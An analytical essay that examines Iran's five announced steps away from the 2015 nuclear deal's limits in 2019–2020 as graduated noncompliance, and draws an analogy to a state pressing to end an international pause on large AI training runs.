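# Breaking an agreement in steps to gain leverage: Iran's nuclear steps of 2019–2020 and a pause on AI training

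## The 2015 nuclear deal and the question it raises for an AI pause

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and six other states and the European Union promised to lift sanctions in return. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran stayed in and kept to the limits for another year. Between May 2019 and January 2020, it stopped observing them in five announced steps, while offering throughout to return to them if it received the economic benefits the agreement had promised. This is graduated noncompliance. It differs from cheating, which a state hides, and from withdrawal, in which a state formally leaves an agreement and ends all its obligations and rights under it.

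The same course might appeal to a state that has joined others in building advanced artificial intelligence, has agreed to a halt in the largest training runs, and now thinks the halt should end. How far the Iranian case can guide such a state depends partly on what Iran had to work with, starting with uranium.

### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5% that most power reactors need, or to about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

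Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium and fluorine, at high speed (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly because uranium's two main isotopes differ so little in mass, so operators link many centrifuges into a cascade. Each machine passes slightly enriched gas forward to the next and slightly depleted gas back to the one before, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran War*.

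Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes at the early stages. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% uranium-235, the level the JCPOA allowed, about 26 remain, and at 20%, four remain. At 90%, there is only one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. In *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reaching 5% accounts for about 70% of the effort. A stock of reactor fuel therefore leaves much less enrichment work for anyone who wants a bomb.

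Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb itself. As a first approximation:

breakout time ≈ separative work still to be done ÷ (number of centrifuges × separative work each does in a year)

Separative work is the standard measure of how much isotope sorting a task requires. The size and enrichment level of Iran's stockpile determine how much of this work remains to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and the number and model of its centrifuges determine how fast it can do the work. Capping only one of these would have left Iran other ways to produce the material quickly. Even with a tiny stockpile, it could have started from natural uranium and finished quickly if it had many fast centrifuges. A large stockpile enriched to 20% would have left so little work that a few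 centrifuges could have done it quickly.

The JCPOA limited all of them together. In early 2020, Brookings, the Washington think tank, estimated that the combined limits had lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about twelve. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) likewise gives a minimum of one year, for at least ten years, provided that Iran used only its declared enrichment plants. An earlier edition adds that the agreement did not explicitly require any such period. Analysts calculated the twelve months from the limits, so Iran could not breach that figure directly. It could only breach individual limits, and each breach would shorten the breakout time by some amount, large or small.

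### The limits and what Iran was to receive for them

Iran concluded the deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. The UN Security Council endorsed it six days later in resolution 2231. The three European states are called the E3. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the text of the agreement. Six of the agreement's limits matter for what Iran did later.

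| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main enrichment plant | 5,060 of the first-generation IR-1 model | 10 years |
| Centrifuge research with uranium | Four newer models only, in small numbers, with no accumulation of enriched uranium | 10 years |
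| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges | 15 years |
| Heavy water | About 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once a rebuilt reactor at Arak came into use | 15 years |

The stockpile limit can be given as 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride or as 202.8 kg of uranium, and the two are easy to confuse. They describe the same amount of material, since the rest of the compound's weight is fluorine, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). The IAEA, whose inspectors measured Iran's compliance, reports the stockpile in kilograms of uranium, so 202.8 kg is the figure to compare with its findings. At 3.67% enrichment, that amount holds only about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one weapon is 25 kg, so even the full permitted stockpile would have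 left Iran far short.

Heavy water can help a state make a bomb from plutonium instead of uranium, because a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produces plutonium. Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to a design that would produce little plutonium, and to offer for export any heavy water it did not need. The 130 tonnes were an estimate of that need. Exceeding that amount would not have brought Iran any closer to a uranium bomb.

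Fordow mattered because it lies underground and Iran had at first kept it secret. According to Brookings, the United States and others believed Iran had meant to use it to produce weapons-grade uranium covertly. But it could hold only a small fraction of the centrifuges that Natanz could.

Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily on request. They had seals and enrichment monitors that sent readings electronically, and they watched the centrifuges in storage continuously. They would therefore quickly detect any move past a limit at these plants and know exactly how large it was. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA that gives inspectors access beyond the sites a state must ordinarily open.

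In return, Iran would get relief from sanctions. The Security Council would end its earlier sanctions resolutions on the nuclear programme. The EU would lift its restrictions on banking, insurance, shipping and imports of Iranian oil and gas, and would let Iranian banks back into SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The United States would stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions in much the same fields, including its efforts to reduce Iran's oil sales, and would allow the sale of passenger aircraft to Iran. The US administration also committed not to re-impose these sanctions. Iran stated that it would treat re-imposition as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and it later based its legal case on this phrase.

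Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. By 16 January 2016, when the relief took effect, the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges (two-thirds of the total) and the core of the Arak reactor, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. In return, Iran mostly received permission for others to trade with it, and a US president could withdraw the American part of that permission with a signature.

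### The US withdrawal and Iran's year of compliance

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the deal. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) called the deal's limits weak and their expiry dates unacceptable, and said that even a fully compliant Iran could come close to a breakout in a short time. He also objected that the deal did not address Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He cited documents that Israel had published the week before as proof that Iran had lied about its past nuclear aims, but he did not base his case on any breach of the deal's limits.

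The sanctions came back in two stages, listed in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) from OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. After 6 August 2018 they again covered Iran's purchases of dollar banknotes, its trade in gold and metals, its government debt and its car industry. After 4 November they also covered the most important sectors: oil, shipping, insurance, and foreign banks' dealings with Iran's central bank. Many of these measures targeted foreign companies. A European refinery or an Asian bank that dealt with Iran risked American penalties, regardless of its own government's position on the deal.

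The remaining parties objected, but they could not keep the US sanctions from crippling Iran's economy, according to *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Erästö's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The chapter connects the oil and banking sanctions with high inflation and unemployment. In January 2019 the E3 founded a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. They had once planned for such a channel to support oil exports, but by the time it existed they had limited it to goods that the United States did not sanction anyway, such as food and medicine. It did not come into operation that year.

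Iran nevertheless kept to the limits. In February 2019, nine months after the American exit, the IAEA found 163.8 kg of uranium in the stockpile and 124.8 tonnes of heavy water. It found no enrichment above 3.67%, no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz and no nuclear material at Fordow. In late May, Iran was still under both stockpile caps, with 174.1 kg and 125.2 tonnes, although it had already declared that the caps no longer bound it, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, citing the agency's next report.

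On 8 May 2019, the day Iran stopped waiting, its government explained the delay in statements collected by The Iran Primer. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that the other parties had asked for time and had promised "practical solutions" to restore trade. President Hassan Rouhani added that Trump had wanted to provoke Iran into leaving at once, and that Iran had refused to do so. The government was defending its next move, and it presented the delay as generosity. Outside analysts thought the delay was more calculated. Dina Esfandiary, a Harvard researcher writing in the political science site Good Authority, argued that Iran's government did not want to lose the international support it had earned by complying. Taking the dispute to the Security Council was also unattractive, because it could have brought back UN sanctions, which bind every state and would have hurt Iran more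 than American sanctions alone. Brookings also thought that Iran greatly valued the sympathy it gained that year. The two accounts are compatible. Waiting cost Iran a good deal of money, but it made the United States look like the party that had broken the deal, and it gave the Europeans, Russia and China a reason to help Iran.

By spring 2019 that help had brought little, and Washington was tightening its measures. In April it announced the end of the waivers under which eight countries still bought Iranian oil. On 3 May it revoked two more waivers, which had let Iran send surplus heavy water to Oman and exchange surplus enriched uranium abroad. Iran had used these exports to stay under the two stockpile caps while its plants kept running. Without them, it had to stop enriching uranium, dilute the surplus or eventually exceed the uranium cap. On 8 May Rouhani announced that Iran would no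 longer observe the two caps, calling this "the reduction of our commitments, not withdrawal".

### Between obeying and leaving a pause

A joint AI project here means a proposed arrangement for several states to develop the most capable AI systems together, under common rules, instead of racing one another. A pause is an agreed halt to training systems above a stated limit. As of October 2026, there appears to be no such project and no binding international pause in force, though pauses have been proposed. Everything below about a dissenting member is therefore an argument from analogy.

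The limit in a pause would probably be a compute threshold. Developers create an AI model by running a very large calculation, called training, on specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Suppose the members set the limit at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in about 116 days. Like the 3.67% cap on enrichment, a compute threshold is a single number that a state can exceed by a little or by a lot. It is also a proxy for what the finished system can do, which is what the members care about, much as the JCPOA's limits were a proxy for breakout time.

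Suppose one member comes to believe that the pause has lasted too long, perhaps because it thinks the safety problem behind the pause has been solved or that states outside the project are catching up. If it keeps obeying, it can argue its case in meetings, but the other members lose nothing if they do nothing. If it leaves, it may lose its vote and its share of the project's chips, research and models, and the others will have reason to treat it as a rival. An attractive middle course would be to announce one training run slightly above the threshold, let inspectors measure it, and promise to stop there if the others agree to reopen the question.

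Unlike this member, Iran in May 2019 was demanding benefits that the agreement had promised and another party had taken away. It could also point to a year in which it had kept its own commitments. The dissenting member might have received everything it was due, and it would be asking the other members to give up a rule they were all still keeping.

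## Iran's five steps and how far each could be undone

Iran published its demands and timetable on the day it took the first step, in the Supreme National Security Council's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019). President Rouhani announced the decision in a letter to the leaders of Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia. The council includes representatives of the supreme leader's office, the government and the armed forces. Brewer and Tabatabai (2019), in *Understanding Iran's Nuclear Escalation Strategy*, concluded that Iran took every step at the highest level and with input from these centres of power, so the other parties had little reason to hope that a rival faction in Tehran would block the next step.

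The council gave the five states 60 days to fulfil their obligations, especially in banking and oil. Until then, Iran would disregard only the two stockpile caps. If the deadline passed without result, Iran would also stop observing the enrichment limit and stop modernising the Arak reactor, and after that it would suspend other commitments "step by step". The council promised, "Whenever our demands are met, we will resume the same amount of suspended commitments". It threatened a strong and immediate response if anyone referred Iran to the Security Council or imposed more sanctions. It cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal as its legal basis.

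In this offer, Iran was much more exact about what it would do than about what it wanted in return. It offered quantities that inspectors could measure. It asked for results in banking and oil, but the council did not say how much oil the other parties had to buy or which payments their banks had to handle. Iran would decide for itself whether they had done enough.

The table gives the five steps in order. Its last column is mostly based on *Restoring Limits on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021), a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a US membership organisation. The fact sheet lists the work needed to return to each limit.

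| Step | Limit | Warning | What the IAEA measured | What undoing it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles, 8 May 2019 | 202.8 kg of enriched uranium; 130 tonnes of heavy water | 54 days between the announcement and the first excess | 205.0 kg on 1 July 2019, 2,442.9 kg on 2 November 2020; heavy water briefly over the limit | Export or dilute the surplus uranium; use, sell or export the surplus heavy water |
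| Enrichment level, 7 July 2019 | 3.67% | 60 days | Above 3.67% on 8 July 2019; up to 4.5% until at least November 2020 | Readjust the centrifuges; export or dilute what they had produced |
| Centrifuge research, 5 September 2019 | Four newer models in small numbers, with no accumulation of enriched uranium | One day | 56 newer machines in place or going in on 7 September 2019; about 400 in three large cascades by February 2020 | Dismantle the extra machines and store them under seal; the knowledge would remain |
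| Fordow, 5 November 2019 | No enrichment and no nuclear material | No serious public warning | Uranium on site on 6 November 2019; 1,044 centrifuges enriching from 22 January 2020 | Stop enriching and remove the uranium |
| Centrifuge numbers, 5 January 2020 | 5,060 IR-1 machines at Natanz | Date predictable, content not | No change; still 5,060 IR-1 machines enriching at the main plant in November 2020 | At first, nothing beyond a new statement |

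### Stockpiles and the enrichment level

In its first breach, Iran exceeded the deal's limit on enriched uranium by only 2.2 kg, holding 205.0 kg on 1 July according to the IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019). Washington had blocked exports of the surplus, but Iran could still have diluted it. Instead, Iran itself announced the breach the same day. The Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, published a week later, judged that a slight excess posed no immediate risk of a bomb and did not significantly shorten the twelve-month breakout time.

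On 7 July, when the 60 days ran out, Iran sent the IAEA updated design information showing that the main plant at Natanz would enrich uranium to as much as 5%. The next day it told the agency that the level was about 4.5%, and the IAEA confirmed with its own monitors that it had passed the permitted 3.67%. Uranium at 4.5% has about 21 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with 26 at 3.67%. An adviser to the supreme leader had suggested that the power reactor at Bushehr needed 5% fuel, but Russia supplied that fuel, and the Arms Control Association saw no practical use for the new level. Iran had enriched to 20% before the deal, so it knew how to go much further, but it stayed at 4.5% until the end of 2020.

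Iran held back the other measure it had threatened for July. On 3 July, Rouhani said that Iran would keep its commitments on the Arak reactor if the remaining parties kept theirs to help rebuild it. Those parties had met Iran on 28 June in the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal, and had noted good progress on the reactor. The Europeans, Russia and China could deliver this help because the United States was still waiving its sanctions on work at Arak, but they had no comparable way to restore Iran's oil sales. This probably helps to explain why Iran carried out one threat and suspended the other.

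The stocks changed more gradually. The table below combines the IAEA's quarterly measurements with its special report on heavy water in November 2019.

| Period | Enriched uranium (limit 202.8 kg) | Heavy water (limit 130 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 241.6 kg | 125.5 t |
| November 2019 | 372.3 kg | 131.5 t |
| February 2020 | 1,020.9 kg | 132.7 t |
| May 2020 | 1,571.6 kg | 132.6 t |
| August 2020 | 2,105.4 kg | 128.5 t |
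| October–November 2020 | 2,442.9 kg | 128.0 t |

The two August 2019 figures come from Metzler (2019), in *UN Atomic Watchdog*, an Associated Press report, and the IAEA (2019). The uranium figure for November 2019 was calculated by subtracting the increase that the agency gave in its next report. That report appears in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) of 15 April. The report with the last figures appears in the Council's second *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020), of 24 November.

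Iran gave up its limit on heavy water six months before exceeding it. On 16 November 2019 it told the IAEA that it had passed the limit of 130 tonnes, and the agency measured 131.5 tonnes the next day. No later measurement was more than 2.7 tonnes over the limit. By August 2020 Iran was back under it, although nobody had met its demands. The IAEA recorded that in the preceding months Iran had produced 3.1 tonnes, shipped 4.9 tonnes abroad and used 2.3 tonnes to make compounds for medical research, and that its plant had closed temporarily for maintenance. The stock measured 128.5 tonnes in August and 128.0 tonnes in November, though the Arms Control Association gives the August figure for November. The amounts seem to have followed production and exports more than bargaining, and Iran never announced its return to the limit as a concession.

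Iran's uranium stock, by contrast, kept growing. According to an account of the IAEA's August report in The Iran Primer (2019), Iran would have had to quadruple the stock and then enrich it to more than 90% to have enough for one weapon. By February 2020, Iran had more than quadrupled it. It kept adding several hundred kilograms a quarter, and in November 2020 the stock was twelve times the limit.

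About 693 kg of this uranium came from research machines and had reached at most 2% enrichment, not 4.5%. Counting each portion at its highest possible enrichment level, the whole stock contained at most about 91 kg of uranium-235. Iran would have lost some of that in further enrichment, but it now had enough to meet the IAEA's figure of 25 kg for one weapon.

Once Iran had dropped the cap on its enriched uranium stockpile, it could increase the pressure every day without announcing anything. The stockpile grew as long as the centrifuges ran, even though the enrichment level stayed where Iran had set it.

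### Centrifuge research

On 5 September 2019, Rouhani declared that all of Iran's research commitments under the deal would be "completely removed by Friday", the next day. Iran had raised its enrichment level slightly and stopped there, but it set no new limit on research.

The deal had allowed Iran to test newer centrifuges with uranium as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium. If operators recombine a cascade's enriched and depleted streams, they get back the gas they started with, so they learn how the machines behave but gain no enriched uranium. On 8 September, Iran told the IAEA that it would alter the pipes on four research lines at its pilot plant in Natanz so that it could collect the two streams separately. It had already done so on two of them, according to the IAEA's first *September 2019 Board Report* (2019).

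Iran also moved quickly to install newer centrifuges. On 7 September inspectors counted 56 that it had installed or was installing, including 30 of a model called the IR-6. The IAEA's second *September 2019 Board Report* (2019) records that by 25 September every cascade on the two altered lines was accumulating enriched uranium or ready to do so. Iran had also begun reinstalling two models it had removed under the deal, the IR-2m and the IR-4. By late February 2020, it was collecting enriched uranium from 164 IR-2m, 164 IR-4 and 72 IR-6 centrifuges.

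The September report also describes an early gap in the inspectors' monitoring. The rotor is the tube that spins inside a centrifuge, and Iran makes the rotors of its newer models from carbon fibre. On 24 September, inspectors found that Iran had started using some carbon fibre that was not under their continuous surveillance. They still watched the rotors being made, but they reported the same problem with the carbon fibre throughout 2020.

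Iran later extended this step without announcing a new one. On 1 June 2020, it told the IAEA that it would stop observing another research commitment, and the agency linked this to Rouhani's declaration of the previous September. The commitment concerned a research cascade that Iran had disabled under the deal by removing the rotors, stripping out the electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Iran now planned to clear away the leftover casings and use the space to test up to 172 newer machines. In the autumn of 2020, it moved the IR-2m cascade from the pilot plant to the main plant at Natanz, where the deal allowed only the old IR-1. By 9 November, Iran had connected the cascade but had not yet fed gas into it.

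### Fordow and the last announcement

In a letter of 5 November 2019, Iran asked inspectors to be at the underground Fordow plant the next day, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). On 6 November they saw that a cylinder of natural uranium hexafluoride had arrived from Natanz and that Iran had connected it to two cascades that had been spinning without uranium since January 2016. Iran first conditioned the machines with the gas, then started enriching on 9 November. By 25 November it was also using two cascades that had stood idle. On 22 January 2020 inspectors found that Iran was using the last two cascades, which it was supposed to convert to making stable isotopes.

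The deal had let Iran keep these 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, so Iran could resume enrichment there without building anything. The move was provocative because Fordow is buried more deeply than Natanz, which makes it harder to destroy from the air. The amount of enrichment was modest, however, and Brewer and Tabatabai noted in December that Fordow was still running below its pre-deal capacity.

Iran announced its fifth step on 5 January 2020, two days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, the government said it was abandoning the limit on the number of its centrifuges, which it called the last key operational restriction. It said it would no longer observe any restriction on its enrichment capacity, enrichment level, stock of material or research. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif wrote the same day that this was the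 final step and that all five were reversible if the other parties effectively carried out their obligations.

The announcement gave no numbers. In The Iran Primer (2020), analysts described possible outcomes ranging from the slow addition of old centrifuges to a return to 20% enrichment. The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, read it in the broadest sense, saying that Iran could now enrich as much as it wanted, wherever it wanted. Two days after the announcement, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave a narrower reading. *Iran Fifth Step of Reducing Commitments Not Mean Exit from JCPOA* (2020), by the state news agency IRNA, reports his explanation that the limits had been lifted in word, and that how much Iran actually enriched would depend on the plans of its atomic energy organisation.

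On 9 March, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that he had seen no change in connection with the announcement (IAEA, 2020). In November, Iran was still enriching at its main plant with the 5,060 old centrifuges it had used under the deal. This step sounded the most sweeping of the five, but it had the least physical effect for the rest of the year. It did allow Iran to go further later without first announcing that another limit had lapsed.

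### The pattern and the exceptions to it

Iran announced its first step on 8 May 2019 and the next four at intervals of 60, 60, 61 and 61 days. Brewer and Tabatabai describe the approach as "bold yet calibrated". Other governments knew when to expect the next step and what Iran wanted in return for cancelling it. Iran chose limits that would make headlines when broken, but it exceeded most of them only slightly and let inspectors stay to confirm this.

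In the first months, Iran's steps shortened its breakout time only slightly. Albright and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, estimated in early September that it had fallen by half a month. In December, Brewer and Tabatabai thought it was still far longer than the two or three months it had been before the deal. Both assessments predate most of the growth in the stockpile.

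Continued inspection mattered more than any single number, because a state that enriches to 4.5% without inspections might be enriching to 20%, and its neighbours would have to plan for that. The IAEA kept the access and remote monitoring it had under the deal. When the pandemic stopped ordinary flights in 2020, the agency chartered aircraft for its inspectors and credited the exceptional cooperation of Austria and Iran for making this possible. Brewer and Tabatabai thought Iran wanted to show it was doing no more than it had threatened, because secrecy would have helped the United States and Israel isolate it.

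Iran gave less warning as the steps went on. In May 2019 it named the enrichment limit 60 days before breaching it. Rouhani gave one day's notice of the research step. There was no serious public warning before the fourth step, at Fordow. A few days earlier Iran had announced new research measures, which many people inside and outside the country mistook for the fourth step. Brewer and Tabatabai suggest that Iran's leaders had seen no success so far and disagreed about how hard to push. Iran still kept to its 60-day schedule, but other governments could now tell only that something would happen, not what it would be.

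Iran also failed at times to cooperate with inspectors on matters outside the five steps. It detained an inspector in the autumn of 2019. The IAEA had also found particles of processed natural uranium at a place Iran had never declared, and it had questions about three such places. In March 2020, Grossi reported that Iran was refusing access to two of them. By September the agency had visited every site it needed to see except one, and it had agreed a date for that visit. These questions concerned Iran's general duty to declare nuclear material, which does not depend on the 2015 deal, but they weakened Zarif's assurance of full cooperation, because inspectors can see every declared centrifuge and still not know what they may be missing elsewhere.

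### What "reversible" could mean

Zarif's claim that Iran could reverse all five steps was only partly true. Iran could get rid of material and take machines apart, but its engineers would still know what they had learned. The inspectors' records would remain complete only as long as Iran let them keep recording.

The uranium stockpile is the simplest case. In November 2020, Iran would have had to remove about 2,240 kg of uranium to return to the limit. It could have shipped this abroad or blended it down to the level of natural uranium. Blending down would have been a sacrifice, because Iran would have had to repeat all the separative work to get the enriched uranium back. Iran had already made a larger reduction before the deal took effect. But it could not export the surplus on its own, because it needed sanctions waivers that Washington had revoked. The Arms Control Association urged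 the new Biden administration to restore them.

Iran could return to the agreed enrichment level just as easily. It would have to readjust its centrifuges, and the monitors at Natanz would quickly show that it had done so. It had probably learned little from enriching uranium to 4.5%, since it had already enriched to 20% years before.

Dismantling centrifuges is also simple, but it is a weaker way to undo a step. Iran could take the extra machines apart and store them under the agency's seal. It had done this with its IR-2m and IR-4 machines under the deal, and it began to reinstall those models within three weeks of Rouhani's announcement. Even with the resin-filled cascade, Iran had lost only some equipment, and it could clear the space and start again with better models. Storage under seal does guarantee that inspectors will notice at once if somebody removes the machines, which gives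 other governments time to react. A smaller complication was that uranium had contaminated the centrifuges at Fordow, so Iran might want to replace them with clean ones from storage before it used the plant for isotopes.

No such procedure can remove knowledge. Iran's engineers could run newer centrifuges together in cascades to learn how much each model enriches and how well the machines work together, then use the results to improve them. Brewer and Tabatabai thought this step was less conspicuous than Fordow but perhaps had the greatest technical impact of all. It could shorten the time Iran would need to deploy advanced centrifuges on a large scale.

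Research was the exception because Iran could return its uranium and heavy water stocks to their earlier levels, but it could not unlearn what its tests had taught it. The research limits were meant to slow Iran's learning, so that after ten years it would know less about advanced centrifuges than it would have known without a deal. When Iran ran the forbidden tests in 2019 and 2020, it gained knowledge that the limits were meant to delay. It could promise to stop testing, but the council's promise to resume "the same amount" of its commitments could not restore the lost delay for the other parties.

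Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible* (Albright and Stricker, 2019) uses the milder phrase "not fully reversible" in its text. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran could not reverse the knowledge it had gained, but expected this to have only a slight effect on the twelve-month breakout time under a restored deal, because the number of machines was small and inspectors would immediately detect any attempt to take them out of storage. The association also took the large number of models under test as a sign that Iran had not yet chosen a successor to the IR-1.

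Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different periods and places. If Iran had returned to the limits, its engineers' experience would have been little use at plants full of old centrifuges and under daily inspection. It would have become useful when the research and centrifuge limits expired, or if Iran had built a secret plant, which Brewer and Tabatabai considered more worrying than a breakout at the declared ones. The association itself proposed that negotiators account for the new knowledge in a follow-up agreement. That means the other parties would have to seek new terms to compensate for it, because returning to the old ones would leave Iran with the gain.

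Gaps in inspection records are hard to fill later. The IAEA keeps a running count of the rotors Iran makes and the centrifuges it has in storage or in use. As long as the count has no gaps, inspectors can tell how many machines exist and where they are. If Iran switches off the cameras for half a year and then switches them on again, inspectors can follow what happens from then on, but for the missing months they depend on what Iran tells them and on whatever traces they can check. Except for the carbon fibre, Iran left this record almost intact in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge only after Iran cut back inspections in 2021 and removed the surveillance equipment in June 2022. By 2024, the loss extended to centrifuges, rotors, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate (IAEA, 2024).

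In February 2021, the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could probably undo its breaches within three months, given enough political will. By then Iran had gone beyond the steps described here by enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow and running two cascades of IR-2m centrifuges at its main plant. The association did not break this estimate down by task, but it is plausible because Iran had completed the much larger reductions of 2015 and early 2016 in about six months.

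The three-month estimate covers the removal of material and machines, but not the research results, which the association treated as a permanent gain. It also assumes that inspectors still had an almost complete record. The association warned that the breaches Iran planned for the rest of 2021 would teach its engineers more and could leave gaps in the record that would be hard to fill, even if Iran later returned to every limit in the deal.

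## What graduated noncompliance is and how it is meant to work

Six conditions describe what Iran did in 2019 and 2020 closely enough to recognise the same tactic elsewhere. A state practises graduated noncompliance if it does all of the following:

1. It breaks some of an agreement's limits, or exceeds them by a limited amount, and keeps the rest.
2. It moves in sequence, so that others can see there are further steps it has not yet taken.
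3. It announces its steps.
4. It ties them to a demand on the other parties.
5. It offers to reverse them if the others meet the demand.
6. It remains a member of the agreement throughout.

The state can adjust the pressure by breaking only part of the agreement at a time. Because it announces both the steps and the demand, other governments know what they could do to end the breach. They also have some reason to bargain instead of treating the agreement as over, since the state is still a member and offers to return to the limits.

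### Neighbouring tactics

Five other courses of action resemble graduated noncompliance, but each lacks at least one of these conditions.

| Course of action | Breaks a limit? | Openly? | Makes a demand? | Offers to reverse it? | Remains a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated noncompliance | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawal | No, the limits no longer apply | Yes | Not necessarily | Only by rejoining | No |
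| Secret cheating | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use of an escape clause | No, if the clause applies | Yes | Not necessarily | Sometimes | Yes |
| Fait accompli | Often, and all at once | Only afterwards | No | No | Sometimes |
| Salami tactics | Often, a little at a time | The state plays it down | No | No | Usually |

An escape clause lets a member of an agreement depart from its obligations in stated circumstances without breaching the agreement. Iran claimed such a right under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the nuclear deal. Whether Iran had that right is a separate question from whether it was using its steps as leverage, because a state can pressure others while believing it is acting lawfully.

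In a fait accompli, a state takes what it wants and leaves others to accept the result. Secret cheating is often a step towards one. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, a study of states that bargained with their nuclear programmes, describes "hiders" that conceal their work in the hope of having a weapon before anyone can stop them. They start to bargain only once they are caught. Iran's steps could not have worked as a fait accompli, because having more uranium would not in itself let Iran sell oil. It needed other governments to act. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, likewise distinguishes coercion, which depends on the other side's cooperation, from brute force, which does not.

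Salami tactics are the hardest to tell apart from graduated noncompliance, because both proceed by small steps. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child who must stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and no step is much worse than the one before. A state that uses salami tactics hopes that nobody will respond to any of its gains, whereas Iran wanted a response to every step and announced a breach of 2.2 kg on the day it happened. But if the others never respond, the results may look much the same. By November 2020 Iran had twelve times the uranium the deal allowed, even though it had hoped to get something in return for giving it up.

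### Borderline cases

Iran gave no serious public warning before it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It announced the step as it took it, and inspectors were there the next day, so the step meets the definition. But it put less pressure on other governments, which can weigh a concession against a step only if they know in advance what the step will be. A state that gave no warning at all and told others only when the work was complete would be presenting a fait accompli.

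Some breaches are ordinary noncompliance and come with no demand. Iran detained an inspector in the autumn of 2019 and later refused access to two sites, but it did not offer to stop in return for oil sales. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) applies a similar test to nuclear programmes in general and leaves out states that never linked their progress to an explicit demand. Iraq could produce small amounts of weapons-usable material by 1987, but Saddam Hussein wanted a weapon to shield his conventional military operations and did not try to trade the programme for anything.

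The most difficult case is a state that keeps announcing its steps and repeating its demand but no longer lets inspectors measure what it does. Reducing access can itself be a step, since a state can do it in part, announce it and promise to undo it. In December 2019 Brewer and Tabatabai listed several forms this might take in Iran, including an end to the Additional Protocol and restrictions on monitoring centrifuge production. They warned that such measures would make it harder to establish a new baseline if the parties ever saved the deal. Once inspectors are out, other governments have to take the state's word for two of the six conditions, because they cannot check whether the next step is as limited as the state claims or whether the state has reversed it. Such a state still practises graduated noncompliance in form, but others have good reason to respond to it as they would to a secret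 cheat.

### Compellence in small parts

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with this warning as an example of deterrence. Other states could comply by doing nothing. Iran wanted other states to do something they were not doing, so its tactic was a form of compellence.

Schelling argued that compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter by making a threat and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to begin the harmful action and continue until the other side gives way. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. Iran's 60-day periods served as deadlines.

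Every threat also depends on a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* quotes Schelling's point that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop I won't". A compellent threat requires a broader promise, because the target must believe both that the harm will end and that the other side will not make further demands once it has seen that threats work.

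A large threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. If Iran had threatened to leave the deal at once and produce weapons-grade uranium, it would have been threatening to provoke an attack on itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed dividing such a threat into a series of smaller ones. The state can carry out the first few without much harm to itself, which shows that it will probably carry out the rest. In one of his examples, a donor's threat to cut off all foreign aid may not be believable, but the donor can easily cut a little each time the recipient misuses the money.

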